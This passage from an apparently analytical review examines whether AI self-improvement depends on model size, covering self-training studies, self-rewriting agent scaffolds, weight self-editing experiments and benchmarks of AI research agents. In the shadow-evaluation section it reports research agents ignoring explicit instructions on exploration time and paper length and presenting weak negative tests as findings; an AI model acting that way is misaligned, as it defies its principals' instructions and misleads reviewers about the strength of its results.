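In a later experiment, larger models improved more, and there was no obvious minimum size for improvement. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) used a model's own comparisons between pairs of answers as the training signal in fields without automatic checks, such as fiction. The trained model beat its untrained version 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters, and this rate rose steadily to 75.2% at 14 billion. Since 50% would mean no improvement, even the smallest model gained a little. Comparing two answers may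 be easier for a small model than scoring one.

On other tasks, the gap rises with model size in something more like a step. Song and colleagues gave the models 288 small Sudoku puzzles on a four-by-four grid. Self-improvement did not work well for most models, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1% of the puzzles and had a gap of about zero, while Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% and filtering raised that by 17 points. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' pre-training data included examples of checking mathematics but few of checking Sudoku, so the smaller models lacked the reasoning to do it unaided. Large size alone was not enough, since Llama-3 70B had a slightly negative gap, while Llama-3.1 70B, with the same number of parameters, had a gap of 5.5 points.

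*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes an even less familiar task. The experiment gave models of 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters tools for examining and editing their own weights, and scored each on six steps towards an edit based on evidence about its own workings. When the models had to work on a damaged copy of themselves, the 2B model reached no step, the 4B and 9B models reached three, and the 27B model reached all six. The 2B model never made an edit in 160 turns. Nine in ten of its blocks of code failed, and it wrote that it was a text model with no real weights to change. The 9B model did edit itself, but its answers all turned into garbled text, and the share of held-out problems it solved fell from 47.5% to zero. One would expect harmful attempts below the onset threshold, and 9 billion parameters were not enough for this task. However, the 27B model's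 score on its own weights is the better of two sessions, so the gap between 9B and 27B could look different with more trials.

### How close self-judgement comes to true labels

A positive gap shows that a model's judgement is useful, but not how much better the model would have done with a perfect judge. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using logic puzzles called Knights and Knaves. In each puzzle, every person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who does which. Adding people makes the puzzle harder.

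Qi and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. For each training puzzle, a model wrote 8 answers and judged each one 16 times. An answer counted as right if a large enough share of its verdicts were positive, and as wrong if the same share were negative. They discarded the rest. Training then made the approved answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. In a second version, which they call multi-turn feedback, the model also criticised its answers and revised them over several rounds. For comparison, they also trained each model using the true solutions to judge its answers.

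| Gemma 3 | Before training | Own verdicts | Multi-turn feedback | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The 4B model gained the most points, but it had more to gain. With the method that worked better for each model, self-judgement achieved about 13% of the improvement from true labels for the 1B model, 72% for the 4B model, and 87% for the 12B model. By this measure, self-judgement gets closer to matching true labels as the model grows.

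Even the 1B model's small gain is doubtful. The 8.4% comes from the best of four settings for how many verdicts an answer needed. The model got worse under the other three, falling to 5.6% at the setting Qi and colleagues normally use. A developer without true labels could not have known which setting to choose.

Qi and colleagues traced the difference between the models to how they judged answers, using a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers for each. The 1B model accepted 16 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, which is barely better than chance. The 4B model accepted 26 right answers and 21 wrong ones. When half the answers are right, filtering would leave a set that is about 52% right for the 1B model and 55% right for the 4B. They stress that the 1B model rejects too many right answers, which leaves it few good examples to learn from. It matters at least as much that the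 1B model accepted right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, because a model that couldn't tell them apart would learn nothing from the answers it kept, however many there were.

Whether revision helps depends on model size for a similar reason. One round of revision changed 27 of the 4B model's 100 answers from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. For the 1B model, the two kinds of change were nearly equal in number, especially on harder puzzles.

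Qi and colleagues call this a capability threshold and suggest that on these puzzles a model needs to start at about 30% accuracy before its verdicts do more good than harm. They are much less confident that a similar threshold holds in general. They see no consensus on whether larger or smaller models suit self-improvement better, cite other studies in which models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters improved, and acknowledge that the result may depend heavily on the subject or the model family. Their own test of another family supports this caution, since Qwen2.5 7B started at 17.3%, well below the suggested threshold, and still improved to 19.4%, though it reached 30.6% with true labels. They also tested only three sizes of Gemma, which is too few to tell whether the ability is emergent, appearing sharply somewhere between 1B and 4B, or grows smoothly with model size.

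Theory gives qualified support to the idea of a minimum starting point. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that a single round of training on a model's own rewards can fail with substantial probability if the starting model is weak enough relative to the amount of data. It also proves that, under its assumptions, repeated rounds gradually reduce the dependence on the starting model.

### Why repeated rounds run out

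In practice, many rounds of self-training have gained little. Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of answering, judging and fine-tuning on Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap, meaning how much a model could gain from its own judgement, started out larger in larger models. On GSM8K it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in every model.

Some of the early improvement came from learning to put the answer in the required format, not from better reasoning. This is why the 7B and 14B models scored higher after the first round than the filter could account for. A study that measured only scores before and after training would have counted this gain as self-improvement.

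Qi and colleagues saw a similar slowdown. Over three rounds of training, the share of puzzles that Gemma 3 4B solved on the first try rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, then 43.3%, then 44.1%. The share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Given enough tries, the model could already solve most of these puzzles before training, and training made it more likely to solve them on the first try. This effect, which researchers call sharpening, can be valuable, but it does not enable the model to solve harder problems.

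Song and colleagues found that training could even narrow the range of solutions a model produces. Over successive rounds, their models did better when given a few attempts at a problem and worse when given many. The likely cause is that a model rejects unusual correct answers and settles on a common wrong one. The narrowing disappeared when they replaced the model's verdicts with the true labels. Using a larger Qwen model as the judge did not prevent it, because that model also made mistakes.

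Song and colleagues' finding that model size does not affect how quickly the gains run out may not generalise. In *Tool-R0* (2026), one copy of a model writes tasks that require software tools and another learns to solve them. The paper reports that smaller models stop improving within a few rounds, while larger ones improve more slowly but for longer. Song and colleagues used a fixed set of questions, so no new information entered the loop after the first round, whereas in *Tool-R0* a more capable model can keep writing tasks that are new and just hard enough. Larger models may therefore keep improving for longer when they have to write their own questions.

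### Small models that improve

Some small models have improved substantially, which counts against Premise 2. The clearest case is *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its system raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 58.8% to 90.0% on MATH, a harder set of problems than GSM8K, and that of a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model from 41.4% to 86.4%.

The small models had a lot of help judging their solutions. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a model that builds each solution step by step, exploring many branches and writing each step both in words and as Python code. Running the code exposes many bad steps. The system trains on the verified solutions and trains a second small model to score steps, which guides the search in the next round. Over four rounds, it worked through 747,000 problems and produced millions of solutions. The system also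 searches when answering, so the final scores measure the whole system and not only what the small model learned. But the result shows that a model with under 4 billion parameters can propose useful steps if something outside it does much of the checking.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) also removes the ready-made problems. One model writes short programming tasks and then solves them. A code executor (a program that runs the code) rejects tasks that don't run properly or don't give the same result every time, and it checks the answers. The model still has to propose tasks worth solving, but it doesn't have to check its own answers. In terms of the gap, the executor accepts almost all right answers and almost no wrong ones, whatever the size of the model.

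It is less clear how far such training carries over to other tasks. Qi and colleagues tested the released *Absolute Zero* models, which start from a base version of Qwen2.5 7B, on benchmarks of their own. These models scored 5.1% and 8.5% on Knights and Knaves, while the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size scored 18.1%. Qi and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't fair, because the ordinary model has had conventional fine-tuning and the *Absolute Zero* models have not.

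*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) challenges the premise more directly, using a training loop with no outside checker. One copy of a base model, the Challenger, writes questions. A second copy, the Solver, answers each question several times, and its most common answer serves as the label. After three rounds, a 3-billion-parameter model had gained almost as much on general reasoning tests as an 8-billion-parameter one (3.65 points against 3.81). The paper reports larger gains for a 4-billion-parameter model, 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning.

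Voting works because it requires less ability than judging. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and divides the other 60% equally among six wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets 10%, so with enough tries the right answer wins the vote, even if the model cannot tell good reasoning from bad. If 45% of its answers instead share the same mistake, the vote reinforces that mistake. Voting therefore requires scattered errors, and small models can meet this requirement on questions near the edge of their ability. Choosing a label by vote is still a form of recognition, so *R-Zero* does not refute premise 1, but it is evidence against the claim that recognition requires a large model.

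Even a reliable outside checker doesn't guarantee lasting improvement, because the training step itself can do damage. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), Qwen2.5 models trained on their own solutions to competitive programming problems, and an automatic grader marked each solution right or wrong. Performance rose and then collapsed, and the same happened with a smaller 3-billion-parameter model. The experiments cover one model family and one simple training algorithm, so a better algorithm might avoid the collapse.

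### Training with no judge at all

All the loops described so far have some way of rejecting bad answers. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) left this step out in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*. Some earlier researchers had reported self-improvement, while others had reported model collapse, a decline in quality when models train repeatedly on text that models wrote. The reports of collapse usually came from very small models, so larger models might avoid it.

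Nakamura and colleagues tested open OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, whose original training text is public. In each round, the model generated a billion tokens of text, either unprompted or from the first few words of a real document, and then continued its pre-training on that text. After three rounds, the 7B model's average score on six benchmarks had fallen from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the 13B model's from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Both also became worse at predicting real text. The 13B model lost slightly more, so going from 7B to 13B gave no protection against the decline.

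Training on the same amount of real text did no comparable harm. It raised the 7B model's average to 60.6 and left the 13B model's unchanged, which suggests that the generated text caused the harm, not the training settings. When GPT-4o compared samples of real and generated text, it preferred the real text in the great majority of cases, and the preference grew with each round.

The generation-verification gap predicts these losses. Using every answer means accepting 100% of the good ones and 100% of the bad ones, so at any model size the gap is zero and only the losses from imperfect training remain. The study therefore supports premise 1 but can't test premise 2, since the models never judged correctness. Nakamura and colleagues did try one filter with the 7B model, sorting the text by how predictable it was to the model and keeping one third. Predictable text isn't necessarily correct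 or useful, and the average score after one round was between 59.5 and 59.9, no better than at the start.

They infer from this that successful self-improvement depends more on the pipelines people design, which bring in outside intelligence, than on the model's own refinement. That is a fair description of *rStar-Math*, which uses code execution and elaborate search. It fits the Gemma results less well, because there people supplied only unlabelled puzzles and instructions for judging answers.

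Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold, treat model collapse as a separate limit, independent of a model's ability. They argue that each generation of synthetic text contains less information than the last, so even a system with perfect knowledge of itself would suffer. If so, building a larger model would not prevent collapse. But Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between the diversity of the generated text and the damage it did, and Song and colleagues kept the range of solutions from narrowing by filtering with true labels. Collapse seems to result from training on synthetic data without adding information, such as whether each answer is correct, rather than from synthetic data itself.

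### Task, verifier and model family

The model size at which this kind of learning begins depends on the task. Qwen-1.5 7B could improve its answers to school mathematics by filtering them, but filtering lowered its score on trivia questions by about a point. Song and colleagues found gaps close to zero on trivia at every size up to 72 billion parameters, although the models often knew the answers. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either, so checking an answer is no easier than giving one, even for a larger model that knows more facts.

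The gap also varies with the verifier, including how its instructions are worded. Qi and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to judge Knights and Knaves answers using four different sets of instructions. Its verdicts were right 68% of the time with the instructions written for these puzzles and 90% of the time with one of the general-purpose sets. Each figure comes from only 60 questions, but the 22-point difference is larger than many of the differences between model sizes. Song and colleagues increased the gap without changing the model by keeping only answers that passed two kinds of check. For Qwen-2 1.5B, the gap was 5.3 points with multiple choice alone, 2.8 with scores out of ten alone, and 7.7 with both.

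Finally, the threshold varies with the model family, a proxy for everything about how the developer trained the model. Llama-2 7B got about as many GSM8K questions right as a Qwen-1.5 model with one fourteenth of its parameters. On Knights and Knaves, Gemma 3 4B gained almost ten points from its own verdicts, while the larger Qwen2.5 7B gained two. Training compute describes a model better than parameter count does, but it doesn't give a common threshold either, because the slopes differ between families.

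Later training can also move the threshold for a model of fixed size. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to solve problems does not by itself make it better at checking its solutions, even on the same task, but training it to check makes it better at solving. Developers who concentrate on performance could therefore build a model that solves problems very well but judges its own work poorly. A smaller model trained to check its work might start a useful self-improvement loop sooner.

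The experiments support only a weaker form of premise 2, which is that within one family, on one task, and with one suitable method of judging, larger models generally get more out of their own judgement. Almost all the models tested have 72 billion parameters or fewer and are far less capable than the leading systems of 2026, so the results are not evidence that a frontier model is below the threshold on school mathematics or logic puzzles. For research, the relevant test is likewise whether the model accepts good research ideas more often than bad ones. A developer can measure that only with a sample of ideas whose value is already known. Such samples are easy to assemble for arithmetic but hard to assemble for research, where finding out whether an idea was good may take a long experiment.

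## Model size and improving code, training and research

Self-training experiments can vary a model's size while keeping almost everything else the same, but they use school mathematics and logic puzzles, which are very different from AI research. Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, or that work on the code for training other models, do tasks more like AI research. Premise 2 (that self-improvement needs a large enough model) is harder to test for these agents because developers rarely publish the sizes of their strongest models, so most of the evidence compares models by capability rather than size.

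### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, found that the same loop helped one model and harmed two weaker ones. Their loop rewrites an "improver", a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs. An improver $I$ takes a program $s$, a function $u$ that scores programs, and a language model $L$, and returns a new program:

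$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

Zelikman and colleagues wrote the first improver themselves. It prompts the model for several better versions of $s$, scores each one, and returns the best.

An improver is also a program, so it can work on its own code. For that it needs a way to score improvers. STOP scores an improver by the average quality of the programs it produces on a set of tasks $D$:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u(I(u,s,L))$$

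In each round, the current improver receives its own code as the program to improve and $\hat{u}$ as the score:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

In the first round, the original improver prompts the model for several rewrites of the improver, tries each one on the tasks, and keeps the one whose results score best. That rewrite runs the second round, and the model's weights stay the same throughout.

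The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten 0s and 1s. A hidden rule labels each string by whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even, but a few of the labels are wrong. A program gets labelled examples and has to label new strings. With GPT-4, average accuracy on new instances rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement.

One of GPT-4's improvers also beat the original on five tasks that weren't used to develop it. On 3SAT, which involves finding values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. On an assignment problem similar to scheduling, it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. Within these narrow limits, the loop had made the system better at improving programs, which is what Yudkowsky meant by recursive self-improvement.

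Average performance fell with GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more in only three of 25 runs (12%), although it started slightly ahead, scoring 65% with the original improver while GPT-4 scored 61%. (GPT-4 tended to write more elaborate programs, and some of them ran out of time.) So a model's skill at the puzzle did not predict its skill at improving the improver.

GPT-3.5 failed in two characteristic ways. First, some of its improvers replaced pieces of code at random, with a low probability for each line. This can seem harmless on short solutions but still break the improver, which is longer. If every line has a 1% chance of damage, a 10-line program survives about 90% of the time and a 60-line program only about 55%. Second, when most of the model's changes were harmful, the best-scoring improver could be one that accidentally returned its input unchanged.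 Once that improver was selected, no further improvement was possible.

These results put the two weaker models below the onset threshold for this loop. All three models had the same outside scoring function, but the weaker two proposed too few good changes to benefit from it. This suggests that proposing improvements can be hard, not just recognising them. The scoring function was also fallible. In an early version, a program that returned its answers in the wrong format received an accuracy of over 1,000%.

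The contrast between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 can't show how much of this was due to size, because OpenAI did not publish either model's parameter count and the two also differ in their training. Zelikman and colleagues thought that better scaffolds and larger budgets might make up for some of a weaker model's limits, but they doubted that STOP would work consistently with any open model then available.

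### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite can spoil every later round. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents instead. Its name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on coding benchmarks.

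In each round, a fixed procedure picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature, and writes it into its own code. The resulting child tries ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, and the more promising agents go on to larger tests. Agents with low scores stay in the archive because their descendants may do better. The best agent's ancestry included two dips in performance.

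After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

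*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes such an agent as a pair

$$\mathcal{A}_t = (\theta, \Sigma_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\Sigma_t$ for the scaffold in generation $t$. Only $\Sigma_t$ changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents stay fixed too.

Jenny Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agents became better at improving themselves. In a comparison run, the original agent made every edit, instead of the improved agents. That run improved at first and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This is some evidence of recursion, although it rests on the assumption that an agent with a better coding score is also better at editing itself.

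Later systems relax parts of this design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a parent agent by its whole line of descendants, rather than assuming that the parent's own score predicts how well they will do. Live-SWE-agent changes its tools while working on a task, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable as well, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

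### How the model affects the gains

The Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent better evidence about its failures. Earlier systems show the agent one failed attempt, while this one can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task.

Suppose a scaffold has 20 parts, each task depends on five of them, and one faulty part causes two failures. An agent that looked at one failure and guessed at random among that task's five parts would find the fault 20% of the time. The two failed tasks share fewer than two parts on average, so a random guess among the shared parts would be right more than half the time. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result under simplified assumptions, including that the agent recognises when two failures have the same cause.

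The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters that uses only 3 billion of them for each token. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the Huxley method raised the model's score from 50.8% to 77.9%, and the Mendel method raised it to 93.2%. Both methods used the same model and the same number of tests and edits, so the extra 15 points came from a better procedure.

Both the Darwin and Mendel teams then put other models into their finished scaffolds. On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people have checked, the results were:

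| Model that wrote the new scaffold | Model that used it | Original scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |

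The same scaffold raised o3-mini's score by 10 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 40.5, so its value depends heavily on the model. A model can also write a scaffold that helps another model more than itself, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did for its successor and a 35-billion-parameter model did for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The capability threshold for using an improvement could therefore differ from the threshold for producing one. A developer could have a cheap model write the improvement and an expensive one use it.

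Liu and colleagues also compared two models from the Qwen family, under the heading "Bigger Model Does Not Always Lead to Better Results". The larger one, Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B-A3B, specialises in coding. With the Mendel method, its score on 60 tasks rose from 33.3% to 41.7%, a gain of five tasks, while the 35B model's score rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, a gain of six, in one run each. With the Huxley method, the larger model gained more, four tasks to the smaller model's three. Relative to its room for improvement, the smaller model did much better under the Mendel method, fixing six of its 19 failures while the larger model fixed five of 40.

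They attribute the result to the smaller model's stronger reasoning. It scores 86.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the larger model scores 74.5%. This explanation is plausible, because an agent has to work out why it failed before it can write a useful edit. But the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. The two models differ in generation and training, and both use 3 billion parameters per token, so $N$ in $C \approx 6ND$ is the same for both.

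In 2023, Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion per token, made its improver worse. Qwen3.6 is smaller on both counts but made its scaffold much better. The two loops are different, and the Mendel method tolerates bad edits better because it keeps an archive. Even so, a parameter threshold based on the 2023 results would have been far too high for 2026.

Not all of these gains are general, and an agent that has improved only at one benchmark is no better prepared to improve itself or anything else. The Huxley scaffold that had improved on Polyglot scored 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, compared with 16.7% for the original. The Mendel scaffold rose to 26.7% on the same test.

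### Faster training code and better algorithms

An agent has to work on training to produce a better model, because a better scaffold doesn't improve the model itself. Anthropic divides training work into engineering (such as writing the code and overseeing the runs) and research.

The most striking progress is in engineering. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. According to traeai's *Anthropic新模型Mythos Preview实现52倍AI代码加速,远超人类专家4倍上限*, a Chinese-language digest of the company's posts, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster. A human expert takes four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The first result dates from May 2025 (Anthropic originally gave May 2024, then corrected it) and the second from April 2026, so the speed-up grew about 17-fold in eleven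 months.

The company does not publish its models' parameter counts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 52-fold speed-up came from model size. The speed-up also depends on how slow the starting code was. Engineers have already spent years tuning the code for the largest training runs, so a model could find far smaller gains there than in a small example. Hardware also limits how fast code can run, while a better learning algorithm helps every later training run.

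*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) is a benchmark designed around that distinction. An agent receives one of ten research repositories and has four hours on one GPU to improve the repository's training algorithm. The benchmark then runs the new code from the beginning for up to twelve hours and evaluates the result with a test the agent could not use during development. The original algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1.

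The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166. In 124 of them, the agent made the repository worse or produced nothing usable. Scores near 1 would be surprising, because a perfect result is often impossible. On one task, it would require predicting every word of a text with certainty. Chi and colleagues have no scores from human researchers for comparison. Differences between the systems are more informative than the low average.

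They tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before and between its actions. OpenAI does not publish their sizes, but the version called Luna is smaller than the one called Sol.

| Reasoning effort | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.126 | 0.065 | 0.091 |
| Low | 0.198 | 0.109 | 0.079 |
| Medium | 0.144 | 0.135 | 0.124 |
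| High | 0.235 | 0.129 | 0.119 |
| Extra high | 0.195 | 0.144 | 0.147 |
| Maximum | 0.245 | 0.228 | 0.139 |

Sol has the highest score in every row. But Terra at maximum effort scores higher than Sol at medium effort, and Luna at extra high effort matches Sol at medium effort for about a quarter of the model fees. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort roughly doubled the average score, a larger change than going from Luna to Sol. In this family, more computation at run time can partly substitute for a stronger model.

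A single task also accounts for most of the stronger models' apparent advantage at maximum effort. On that task, agents had to improve the training of a 3-billion-parameter model on a board puzzle. The successful agents worked out the best moves and trained the model to imitate them. Sol and Terra both did this and scored 1.0, while Luna scored 0. Without this task, the averages at maximum effort would be 0.162 for Sol, 0.143 for Terra and 0.155 for Luna. The difference between Anthropic's models is more robust, since Claude Opus 5 stays ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at maximum effort even without the puzzle (0.231 against 0.163). But there was only one attempt for each task and setting, so small differences are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

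Scores depended more on what the agents changed than on how much they spent. Of the 263 submissions that made a recognisable change, 141 altered only training settings, such as duration or learning rate, and scored 0.126 on average. The other 122 changed how the model learned and averaged 0.226. The share attempting this second kind of change rose from 8% with no reasoning to 64% at maximum effort. Stronger systems attempted it more often, which explains part of the difference in scores, but much of the weakness lay in what the agents decided to try.

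### Research without a fixed score

AI4AI-Bench gives the agent a target to improve and a quick way to check progress, but much research provides neither. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) rates most earlier benchmarks of AI research, including RE-Bench and MLS-Bench, as covering only part of AI development.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a different test, which they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect that a model for tables of data is receiving data unlike what it expects. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, GPUs for experiments and full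 web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed its work.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this in advance expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

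The original authors nonetheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, much like those of the human researchers, but dropped them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They then presented these failures as findings. One reviewer objected that testing a few unsuccessful signals inside a model could not show that no useful signal existed.

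Model size is one possible explanation for the failures, but Kirgis and colleagues did not vary it. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that a quirk of one model or scaffold caused them. The repeat doesn't show whether a larger model would have succeeded. They plan to test newer models.

Limited context explains some of the failures better. The agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be, as one would expect from a system that loses track of its early instructions. But the agents made their most damaging choices early. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and one settled on a method after five hours, though it had planned 42 hours of exploration. They also could not simply have forgotten what was wrong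 with their work, because AI reviewers told them repeatedly. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

Poor research judgement best describes the agents' problem. They did not know when a negative result was strong enough to act on, which criticisms were fatal, or when to start again. They also finished with more than half of their model budget unused. The collaborators disagree about whether to call the problem poor judgement, a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of an idea.

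The AI reviewer rejected the bad papers that the agents could not avoid producing, but this does not establish a generation-verification gap that a developer could use for training. Under the measure from *Mind the Gap*, a useful judge has to accept good work more often than bad work. The reviewer never saw a good paper, so it might reject everything.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. No one knows how much of the work at a leading developer resembles these open-ended questions. If most of that work is raising a known score, agents with poor judgement could still speed it up a great deal.

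### Substitutes for parameters

The experiments so far show several ways to get better results from a model without making it larger, including changes to post-training. In the board puzzle from AI4AI-Bench, the original algorithm produced a 3-billion-parameter model that solved 17% of new puzzles. After an agent replaced that algorithm with imitation of the best moves, a model of the same size solved all of them. This is a narrow task with a known solution method, but the new algorithm would have changed any model-size threshold set for it.

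Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. One starting point in AI4AI-Bench is a 1.5-billion-parameter model made this way. With further distillation, it scores 43.6% on problems from AIME, a demanding mathematics competition for school students. Llama-2 70B, with nearly 50 times as many parameters, scored 48.4% on the grade-school problems in *Mind the Gap*. Larger models can also carry out this kind of improvement for smaller ones. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of Luna and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the model's 81-page system card does not mention this.

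Run-time computation and scaffolds also work together. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen3.6 with an evolved scaffold beat GPT-5 on Polyglot with roughly 117 times fewer parameters. The ratio relies on an outside estimate of GPT-5's size. The comparison is also uneven, because the evolved agent runs a task's tests and can repair its answer up to five times, whereas the public leaderboard lets a model see the test results only once. Extra run-time work, guided by tests, therefore accounts for much of the apparent saving in parameters.

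Better algorithms also reduce the training compute that a given ability requires. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely because they measure different things. An estimate of about threefold a year, close to the one Cunningham and colleagues use, mainly reflects how much less compute a newer model needs to predict text equally well. An estimate of about sixfold a year measures the reduction in compute needed to reach the same score across a range of benchmarks, which also captures some gains from post-training. The highest estimates, 16 to 60 times a year, measure how much less compute a later developer needs to match an earlier leading model. This reduction is the largest because later developers can use better data and distil from stronger models.

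| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed in two years for what takes $10^{26}$ FLOP now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 16 times | 10 months | $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 60 times | 7 months | $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ |

Over two years, the lowest and highest rates produce estimates that differ by a factor of 400. The catch-up rates apply to a developer who crosses the threshold after another has, but not to the first to cross it, who has no stronger model to distil from. The rates may also differ between small and large models, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' study.

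Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argues that an agent with frozen weights must eventually reach a ceiling, but that rewriting the scaffold can first widen the range of changes it can make. Extra attempts alone would not widen that range. Choosing the best answer from several agents only reaches the best agent's ceiling sooner, though a majority vote can exceed that ceiling if the agents fail on different tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez proposes an experiment to test the argument but has not run it. If the argument is right, the model could limit how far scaffold-rewriting can go, even though no particular model size determines where it starts.

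## Effective context and memory

Premise 3 is that worthwhile improvements are long tasks, and that long tasks need a long effective context or a good external memory. Better memory would probably have prevented only some of the failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw in their research agents. Testing the premise requires finding out how much of its earlier work a system must be able to use, and whether that work has to stay in the model's context window.

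### One lesson, four places to keep it

Suppose an agent has one day to make a small language model train faster. In the first hour it tries a larger batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each parameter update), and the training run fails. The agent works out that large batches are safe only if the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, starts low and rises slowly. Seven hours later it is about to try a large batch again.

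The lesson is still in the context window if everything the agent has read and written since then also fits there. It is in the effective context only if the model uses it, by raising the learning rate slowly this time. If the agent wrote the lesson in a file, it is in external memory, where it can last for years but helps only when the agent opens the file. If further training has adjusted the model's parameters to reflect the experience, the lesson is in the weights. The model then keeps it for its next project without needing a file or space in the window, but people can't easily inspect the lesson or remove it if it was wrong.

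An agent can outgrow a context window in a day. If it writes 50 tokens a second for eight hours, it produces

$$50 \times 3600 \times 8 = 1{,}440{,}000$$

tokens, before counting the code, logs and papers it reads. Many leading models of 2026 accept about a million.

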